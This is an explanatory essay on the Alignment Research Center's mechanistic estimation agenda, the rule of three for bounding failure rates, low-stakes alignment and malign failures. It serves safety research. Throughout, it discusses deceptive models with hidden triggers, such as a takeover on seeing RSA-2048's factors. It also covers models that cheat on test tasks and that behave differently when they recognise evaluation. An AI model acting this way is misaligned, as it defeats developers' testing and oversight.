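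A mechanistic defence might transfer better. A deceptive model needs some internal process for concluding that training is over, and this process would be active on the trigger but inactive on most training inputs. A monitor that could recognise the process would work whether chance or the model's own reasoning had determined the trigger. Nobody has such a monitor for large models, and the defence for decision trees works only because the size of a leaf is easy to calculate.

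The Alignment Research Center suggests ways to make the game more like deception. One version would let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Others would limit the attacker's computing time or require the original model to be trained on a data set. Another would show the defender a record of the attacker's computation, since developers can observe all of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the center's current plan for aligning a powerful AI, which begins by monitoring training for structure as it enters the model.

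In the circuit theorem, a defender with a complete record could defeat the attacker, because the record would contain her full key. The defender could use the key to compute the right answer at the trigger and compare it with the model's answer. Ordinary training produces no single key, so developers would have to work out which parts of a very long record explain what the model will do.

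## Guarantees averaged over training runs

To find out how often a model fails, a developer usually runs it on many random inputs and counts the failures. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes that an algorithm that reads the model's weights should be able to predict its average output at least as accurately as this sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC calls this 2025 conjecture the matching sampling principle and states it for random weights, for every possible setting of the weights, and for the models a training procedure returns, with accuracy averaged over random seeds.

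### Catastrophes too rare to sample

ARC wants such an algorithm mainly to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. In its plan, a slow but careful AI system labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers look for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as common as possible, then train the model to make them rarer on that distribution. Both steps require an estimate of the catastrophe rate, and random testing can't supply one when catastrophes are very rare.

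Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Then all three hold on one input in 10¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each on a million inputs and multiply the results, using about 3 million inputs in total.

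Three million inputs is a bare minimum, because a sample of one million has a 37% chance of containing no example of a given condition. With 100 million inputs per condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth and would still require billions of times fewer inputs than random testing.

The estimate is reliable only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². The estimator therefore needs a justification for assuming independence, based on the structure of the model and the detector. ARC doesn't expect people to understand such justifications in a real network. An explanation could be as long and unreadable as the list of weights, provided an algorithm can use it.

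### What "mechanistic" excludes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires the estimator to be mechanistic, which roughly means that it must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. Mike Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, illustrates this with the Liouville function from number theory, which is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. For example, 6 = 2 × 3 gets +1, and 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 gets −1. The problem is to estimate the function's average over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

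Suppose someone evaluates the function at 1,000 random numbers and the results add up to 30. Sampling gives an estimate of 30/1,000, or 0.03, for the function's average, on the assumption that the other billion numbers give similar results. A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values at different numbers are independent. The expected sum of the remaining values is then zero, so the estimate is 30/2³⁰, or about 0.00000003.

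If those presumptions are right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, as it would be for a billion coin tosses. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about 0.00003, while the sampling estimate is typically off by 0.03. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, implies that the true average shrinks at essentially the coin-toss rate as the range grows. Treating the 1,000 numbers as representative would violate the rule, but picking them at random does not.

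The same caution can also make an estimator much worse. Suppose a model with 100-bit inputs always outputs 1, but a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average of 0. After 100 runs, sampling gives the correct average of 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2¹⁰⁰, or practically 0. To do better, the estimator needs advice, meaning extra information about the structure that makes the model output 1.

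ARC accepts this handicap because a deceptive model can behave well on every input anyone tries. The rule also applies to parts of a model, so an estimator can't treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the matching sampling principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

### Where "for all" and "on average" apply

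Let μ be a model's average output over random inputs, and V the variance of its output. Averaging the model's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of μ with an expected squared error of ε²V. For every ε, the estimator G may use about as much computing as this sampling does, and its expected squared error must be at most ε²V.

| Form | Models covered | Advice | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
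| Random weights | Weights θ drawn at random | None | E_θ[(G − μ)²] ≤ ε² E_θ[V] |
| Every weight setting | Every θ | For each θ, some advice no longer than a constant times θ | For every θ: E_c[(G − μ)²] ≤ ε² E_c[V] |
| Train and explain | For every training algorithm, the weights it returns from seed s | An explaining algorithm builds it from the same seed, in about the time training takes | For every training algorithm: E_{c,s}[(G − μ)²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[V] |

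The context, c, is a randomly chosen question about the model and is given to G as input. ARC added it because the advice could otherwise state the answer. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for the advice to contain an answer to each. ARC asks only for accuracy on average over c, because a particular c could encode a program that is extremely hard to predict.

When the guarantee is averaged over random weights, G can be badly wrong about some networks, as long as random draws rarely produce them. When it must hold for every weight setting, an attacker may choose the weights and even obfuscate them. The advice only has to exist, though, which makes this requirement easier to meet. It could include a secret key that the attacker has destroyed and nobody could recover. ARC acknowledges that a guarantee of this kind isn't very useful by itself.

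"Train and explain" requires advice that developers can find. The explaining algorithm has access to the training run and builds up advice as training builds up the weights. If it takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. If both algorithms had unlimited time, training could search for the worst possible weights and the explaining algorithm for the most helpful advice, so the requirement would become the version that covers every weight setting.

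Christiano's earlier standard covered every plausible model, but nobody had written down which models were plausible. This form avoids that weakness because the training algorithm determines how much each model counts. But G can fail on rare seeds. Suppose nearly every seed gives a model that fails on 10% of inputs, and G predicts this exactly. Even when G has the computing time of 10,000 tests, the bound allows it to predict 10% for a model that fails on every input, if only about one seed in 90,000 produces such a model. A developer who ran that model on a few random inputs would notice the problem almost immediately.

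Matching random testing would also be little help with catastrophes, since random testing is so bad at finding them. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every model would do far better than sampling on highly structured models, such as trained networks. That hope is not part of the principle, but most of the safety benefit depends on it.

G may also have to rely on advice it can't check. Suppose a training algorithm tries millions of random weight settings and keeps the one whose average output is highest by luck. An explaining algorithm with access to the search can report that the weights are unusually lucky, but it has no short proof of this. ARC thinks relying on such unverified advice is acceptable. In the version of the guarantee that covers every weight setting, requiring G to verify its advice would mean multiplying its time budget by the length of the weights, which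 ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

### Why ARC expects explanations to exist

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. This happens for 1/8 of inputs. An estimator that treats the two conditions as independent gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Advice that x₂ appears in both conditions can correct the mistake.

Other facts are accidental. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, with no pattern, and is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The advice should identify the 10 bits, and the estimator should then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If the estimator has time for only 512 of them, it can count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random tests. ARC asks only that the estimator match random testing in general because the gains can be this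 small.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every possible output comes from exactly one input.

The coincidence is that, in a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. If the outputs were random, the chance of finding none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have this property, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

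ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm that reads a circuit and some advice, and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If 99% became 100%, so that the checker never accepted a circuit without the property, acceptance would prove that a circuit has the property, and every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it. Deciding whether a circuit has the property is at least as hard as every problem in the class coNP, so the stronger conjecture would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

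The remaining 1% also allows for mistakes that arise from chance. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. For each setting of the unchanged bits, we would expect only about one input ending in n zeros to give an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that the circuit has no such input is about 37%. The checker has to accept the circuits that have none. It has no evident way to tell them from the others, so it will probably accept those too. Random circuits hardly ever leave so many bits unchanged, so these mistakes fit easily within the 1%.

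A proof of the conjecture wouldn't show how to find advice for a trained network. A disproof could matter more, since ARC says it might then change direction and lose faith that neural networks are explainable.

### Results for random problems and networks

ARC's completed results are for random cases, where there is no learned structure to explain and G needs no advice. In one problem, an algorithm receives several random directions in space and estimates the probability that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. Each condition defines a half-space, so this probability is the size of the half-spaces' intersection.

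If k conditions were independent, the probability of satisfying all of them would be 2⁻ᵏ. But two conditions whose directions have a correlation of 0.1 are both satisfied 26.6% of the time instead of 25%, and such effects add up. ARC's algorithm includes one half-space at a time and, to keep the calculation manageable, replaces the result after each step with the best approximation by a low-degree polynomial. With 100 dimensions and the computing time of a million random tests, it uses polynomials of degree 3.

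The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this approach to counting the solutions of random logical formulas. For both problems, the algorithms roughly match or beat random sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors. ARC's method for permanents, a kind of sum over a matrix's entries, still performs worse than sampling when the entries are random zeros and ones.

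*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains ARC's main result for neural networks. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed function to each total. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The goal is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

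Calculating a single neuron's average output takes no sampling. If the input to its ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

In a whole network, the totals in later layers are not exactly normal, and neurons depend on each other. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which tracks summary statistics called cumulants from one layer to the next. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution is from normal. When the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

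At a fixed depth, the best version provably reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so the error for unusual networks can still be large.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, it was less efficient than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.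 Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate has to be extremely precise.

The results for rare events are more encouraging for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer network so that its average output became the probability of crossing a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, their method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Random testing with that budget would usually find no examples. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities approached 1 in 57 million.

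The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also trained a small network to imitate a random one, using the mechanistic estimate of its error instead of sampled errors. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable for random weights but become less so as training changes the weights. ARC has since set up a contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

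### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because high-order cumulants matter little there, but training can make one of them important. Suppose 20 neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training makes their product always +1. Any 19 of them still behave like independent coin tosses, so an estimator that tracks only cumulants up to the fourth order would miss this dependence. With advice that identifies the product, the estimator could track it.

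The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained. The network's output, before a final fixed function, is close to a polynomial in its inputs. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the advice can list the polynomial's coefficients. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from them. Brute force is fast enough for this when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for an efficient method in 2025.

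A more general idea is to describe unusual weights as a typical draw from a different distribution. Suppose a network's 1,000 neurons form 500 identical pairs. This would be extremely unlikely if the weights were random and independent, but it is typical of the procedure "draw 500 random neurons and copy each one". Describing the network this way also takes about half as many numbers. An estimator designed for that procedure could treat the network as an average case. ARC hopes that any structure that would make an estimator inaccurate would also make the weights compressible in this way.

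This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, but it isn't clear that training can find the right compression in time. ARC already doubts the simplest version. If a model begins by applying a one-way function to its weights, the useful structure may be in the function's output, and compressing the weights might not reveal it. Winer suggests that the advice may have to describe a process that could have produced the network. ARC also plans to watch training, which it thinks is necessary to deal with obfuscation, but Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand how the two ideas are related.

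Winer also admits that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Size isn't the only obstacle. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as hard tests for anyone trying to explain a network completely.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

The Alignment Research Center's website links to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, about obstacles to its plans. Matolcsi left in January 2025, so he was criticising an earlier version of the agenda, but several of his objections still matter.

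Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some such facts as given. But an explanation that also took "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as given would miss deception completely. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts to allow.

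He also worried about how an explaining algorithm would divide its time. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looked for the deepest explanation could run out of time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reached anything relevant to deception.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan no longer needs to divide effort this way. The advice should describe the structure that training put into the model, and the estimator can handle unstructured details by taking more time on each question. In a purely computational setting, ARC now expects to explain everything. For example, it should be possible to predict how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of computation.

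For real-world data, ARC would accept simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", and try to derive the model's behaviour from them. A method that prefers simple facts shouldn't start by assuming "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. This answer is reasonable in principle, but it makes the plan more ambitious, since ARC now has to explain all of a model's learned structure. The researcher who replied acknowledged that the changes move the difficulty to earlier steps.

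Matolcsi raised a related problem about explanations that appeal to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, an explanation of an AI's good results might rely on another AI that it built, without showing whether that second AI gets those results honestly. ARC agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align its successors, and said its agenda doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

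Winer argues that it should be safe to learn about the data from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. Winer's reason is that gradient descent has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature to do so.

Assuming a particular distribution can even reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose papaya weights follow a normal distribution with a known spread but an unknown mean, and the newcomer wants to know what share exceed a limit that is in fact three standard deviations above the mean. She could count the papayas over the limit in a sample, or use the sample to estimate the mean and calculate the share from it. The calculation needs about 70 times fewer papayas for the same accuracy. But if very heavy papayas are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the calculated share will be wrong however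 many she weighs.

Real prompts are much harder to describe than papaya weights, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on how to describe them. He also says he can't explain how ARC would detect a model that gets good results for the wrong reasons, and suspects that none of his colleagues can either. ARC has mostly paused its work on detecting such models. It has also given little recent thought to which goals it would train a model to pursue.

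### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He bases this partly on the history of mathematics, where people have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and usually explained them by hand, but he still gives it less than even odds.

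The comparison with mathematics is weaker for neural networks. Mathematicians can choose which patterns to study and may spend decades on one. An explaining algorithm would have to keep up with a training run and explain whatever the run produced.

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as the most promising single backup. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

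These are personal estimates, and the matching sampling principle doesn't yet provide a way to check them. But Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Winer writes that finding good toy examples of learned structure would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

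## When a low average failure rate is enough

After training, a developer can measure a model's failure rate by testing it, without assuming anything about the hypothesis class or how training chose the model. But a finite number of tests can only give an upper bound on the failure rate, and whether that bound is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### What a clean test record shows

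Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a developer tests it on n independent draws from those inputs. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

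p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate. If people then use the model a billion times, anywhere from zero to about 300,000 failures would be consistent with the test results.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A model that failed more often than 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that the failure rate is below 3/n can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that the model was deceptive and would misbehave on one input in a million. Such a model would pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so seeing no failures would lower her estimate only from 10% to 9.9%.

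The rule is a special case of the formula for finite hypothesis classes, m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε, with a single hypothesis in the class. The formula also applies when developers use the same tests to choose a model. If they try 1,000 candidates and keep one that passes every test, the bound rises from 3/n to about 9.9/n, because testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance.

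Tests that aren't independent weaken the bound too. A set of 10,000 prompts might consist of 1,000 questions, each in ten wordings. If the model always gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, the developer effectively has 1,000 tests, and the bound is 0.3%.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes little more than twice as many tests, because the bound rises only to about 6.9/n. Demonstrating a very low failure rate can take far more. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses should produce fewer than one failure on average, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. She would also have to start again after retraining, because those tests were run on the old model.

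### Errors that people can correct

For a spam filter, 300,000 mistakes in a billion messages would be an excellent result. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Then only the average matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. The AI also must not be able to corrupt its training or seize resources from people before they can correct it.

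Under these conditions, developers can largely stop worrying about distribution shift. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs fixes the problem, and the mistakes made before then do little harm.

Christiano's formal version compares the AI with an aligned model over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain on the results. The goal is a total shortfall of at most a constant times

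ρ × k × √T.

Dividing the bound by T gives ρk/√T per decision. Suppose k is 100 and no decision can cost more than $1. Ignoring the constant, the bound after 10,000 decisions is $1 per decision, which is no lower than the maximum we assumed. After 100 million decisions it is 1 cent. If one decision could cost $1 billion, the bound after 100 million decisions would still be $10 million per decision.

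The loss from a decision includes its later consequences. Christiano defines it as the value people lose if the AI makes that decision and every later one is aligned. Suppose a fully aligned AI would achieve a value of 100. The AI's first decision lowers the achievable value to 98, and its second lowers it to 97. The total loss of 3 is the sum of the losses from each decision, 2 and 1, so an AI that does nearly as well as an aligned one at each step also does nearly as well overall.

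This resembles the regret bound for Hedge, and gradient descent provably meets such a bound when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly. He gives a plausible argument rather than a proof, based partly on the claim that any satisfactory alignment method must already ensure that the aligned model isn't much harder to find than the unaligned one.

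The low-stakes argument also assumes that developers can tell a good decision from a bad one. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. Things could still go very wrong there if people couldn't understand what each step was doing. So even when stakes are low enough that developers don't need to prevent every error, they still have to score the AI's decisions correctly.

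One reader of Christiano's post later argued that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. This looks premature, since some current models cheat in more than half of their attempts at test tasks where cheating is possible.

### Errors that people can't correct

An average failure rate can be low enough even when a single failure would be irreversible. If p is the average failure rate per use, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is roughly N × p when that product is small. At a rate of one in a trillion, the chance of any failure in a billion uses is about 0.1%. But showing by testing that the rate is this low would take 3 trillion tests without a failure. The main problem with averages in high-stakes settings is that nobody can measure rates that small by counting failures.

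Failures may also happen at the same time. Imagine 1,000 copies of a model, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 days. If they fail independently, developers see about one failure a day and can start work on a fix. If the same event makes every copy fail, there may be no failures for years, then 1,000 on one day. The average failure rate is the same, but in the second case retraining comes too late.

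### Malign and benign failures

In 2018, Christiano suggested asking for a worst-case guarantee only against malign failures, in which a model stays competent but uses its abilities for a harmful end. In a benign failure, the model handles an unfamiliar input incompetently. For example, a robot fails benignly if it serves a poisonous papaya because it has never seen that variety. It fails malignly if it recognises the poison, serves the papaya anyway and hides the label. "Benign" refers to the cause of the failure rather than the harm, which may be fatal in both cases.

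The no-free-lunch theorems show that nobody can expect a model to be competent on every possible input. Christiano thought that avoiding only malign failures might be feasible because they require intelligence, which a model gets from training. Gradient descent improves only the parts of a model that affect its results on the training data, so a part that almost never does anything on that data can't become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore rely on parts that also run during training, where developers can look for them.

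He also wanted an overseer much smarter than the model. He hoped to build it by amplification, a proposal for combining many calls to a weaker system into a stronger one. The overseer could then recognise malign outputs. Developers would need a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophic, which is a far narrower requirement than never being wrong.

The boundary between the two kinds isn't always clear. An AI might predict what people want and then search for the plan that best fits its prediction. A small mistake in the prediction is only incompetence, but it makes the AI search competently for a plan people don't want. Christiano hoped that building AI to accept correction, rather than to find the best possible plan, would make the boundary sharper, but he called this hope highly speculative. He also listed the difficulty of the worst case among the most likely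 reasons that aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

### Three ways to look for malign failures

Christiano listed three groups of techniques, and Rohin Shah, who had doubts about all of them, replied.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on what it finds. Christiano worried that some failures will always be too hard to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching finds 24 failures, and a thousand years finds only ten more. Shah pointed out that the adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that developers would struggle to know that it had.

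The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes adversarial training as having become the most common way of reducing risk in AI systems, but gives several reasons why it can still fail. Users may try inputs the testers never considered, or search for harmful ones with more resources than the testers had. A deceptive model may also behave well whenever it detects signs that it is in training.

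Verification aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. Proofs about large networks are hard to find, and nobody can write down exactly what "badly" means. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model as the definition and proving that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. Shah replied that most verification methods need to query the definition freely, which would take a lot of compute with a slow model. He expected a proof to need many times more queries than training, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments. Christiano wasn't sure this was true in general. If the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard, checking the property might add little to the compute needed for training.

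Progress on this approach has been modest. In 2026, Le and Cao's verifier often failed to find a proof even for small classifiers of handwritten digits.

The third route, transparency, means looking inside the model. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. Tests might show that the humans always solve the problems, but the aliens would have to read their thoughts to learn that the humans work because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way out.

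Shah thought transparency would add safety but couldn't guarantee it, since nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Christiano worried that if developers keep training away the failures their tools reveal, they may be left with failures the tools can't reveal. He thought that developers should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

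Transparency tools have improved enough to be useful in safety testing. Anthropic now uses them to check whether a model internally treats a situation as a test. This use fits Shah's description because the tools add evidence without ruling out other failures.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers who can't find a failing input might still estimate how likely one is. ARC suggests treating a team of testers as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team never finds a catastrophe, its process might have a one in a trillion chance of finding one, and a good estimator could detect this property of the model.

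The estimate wouldn't have to be very accurate. An AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because a catastrophic action is usually complicated. A deceptive model sometimes chooses such an action deliberately, so its rate of catastrophic actions should be far higher than a sound model's, even if both are tiny. It would be enough to notice that the model would take such an action under some conditions.

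ARC's proposed method passes a simplified description of the model's activity from each layer to the next, as the mechanistic estimators for random networks do. One version describes each layer as a sum of independent features. Choosing which features to keep is difficult. A feature for "lethality" might be essential for predicting catastrophes but nearly useless for describing ordinary inputs, so a method designed to describe typical behaviour well will tend to drop it.

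In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several estimators on real but small language models, with one, two or four layers (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). They built inputs by choosing each token (a word or part of a word) independently. In place of a catastrophe, they picked an arbitrary token, such as "tree", and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. Each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model about a billion times.

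The methods that did best used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains three particular words, each of which appears independently with probability 1/1,000. The failure rate is one in a billion. If a tester makes each word appear half the time, about one prompt in eight will produce a failure. Each failure is weighted by (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion, so the estimate is 1/8 × 8 in a billion, which equals the true rate of one in a billion. With 10,000 prompts, the estimate would typically be within about 3% of the true rate.

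The tester has to know which words to favour. Wu and Hilton's methods used gradients, which show roughly how a change to the input would affect the output. Gradients help less if the trigger is hidden. Hilton gives the example of a hash function, which makes it hard for a tester to work back from a particular result to an input that produces it.

Their own method split the activity in the model's last hidden layer into two parts for each sampled input, then combined every first part with every second part. This gives 10 billion combinations from 100,000 samples, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one at a time. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. It did better than plain sampling, which at these probabilities amounts to guessing a constant, but worse than importance sampling.

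David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, calls this a negative result for ARC's methods in *Low Probability Estimation*. He doubts that the harder versions are possible. One example is estimating how likely a chatbot, given ten random words from the dictionary, is to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities.

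Hilton hopes developers can describe a suspicious situation without producing a convincing example of it. For example, a model might behave well until it believes the year is 2032. Fake newspaper articles from 2032 may contain mistakes that reveal the test, such as the wrong president. But if developers randomise the president's name and other details, some combination may convince the model, and an estimator could detect the danger without finding that combination.

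Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's that is harder to deal with. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes nobody has found. A model could behave well until it sees the two primes, then attempt a takeover. The chance that random guesses would include them is astronomically small, so training against the estimate would hardly change the model. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept an indirect description of its inputs, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". Such a description could in principle cover the two primes too, but developers would have to think of describing them.

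*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, predicts rare failures from ordinary test results. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same query can get a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer for each query and tracked how the highest probability rose as they added queries. The rise was predictable enough that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

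Extrapolating from the riskiest queries can reveal more than counting failures. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A tester who runs each of the 1,000 queries once will almost certainly see no harm, and can use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate. But if the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer.

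Forecasts like this assume that untested queries come from the same source as the tested ones and follow the same trend. That is reasonable for queries from ordinary users. It would be wrong for a model that fails only when a query contains the factors of RSA-2048, because no test query would raise the probability of failure even slightly, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

### Models that can tell tests from use

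The rule of three, like most of learning theory, assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Choosing test prompts at random can make this nearly true for an ordinary model, but random choice isn't enough if the model can detect some difference between testing and use and behave better when tested.

Let p be the rate at which a model fails when it doesn't recognise a test, and q the share of tests it recognises. If it never fails in a test it recognises, its failure rate in testing is (1 − q) × p. The bound on p after n clean tests is then

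3 / (n × (1 − q)).

With 10,000 clean tests and q = 0.96, the bound is 0.75% instead of 0.03%, and a billion uses could include 7.5 million failures. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests gives a bound.

This kind of recognition has become common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

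This 96% can't simply replace q in the formula, because it counts every run in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation, including any in which it decided that the situation was real. It is also an average over the runs of one test. The rule of three relies on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. If the model also wondered about evaluation in 96% of its ordinary work, and acted the same way each time, the tests would still be representative.

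Another measurement is closer to what the formula needs. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge score how much the model's awareness of being tested had influenced it. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to mean that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. That seems right, because two models could have the same 43% even if one only changed its tone and the other hid a sabotage attempt.

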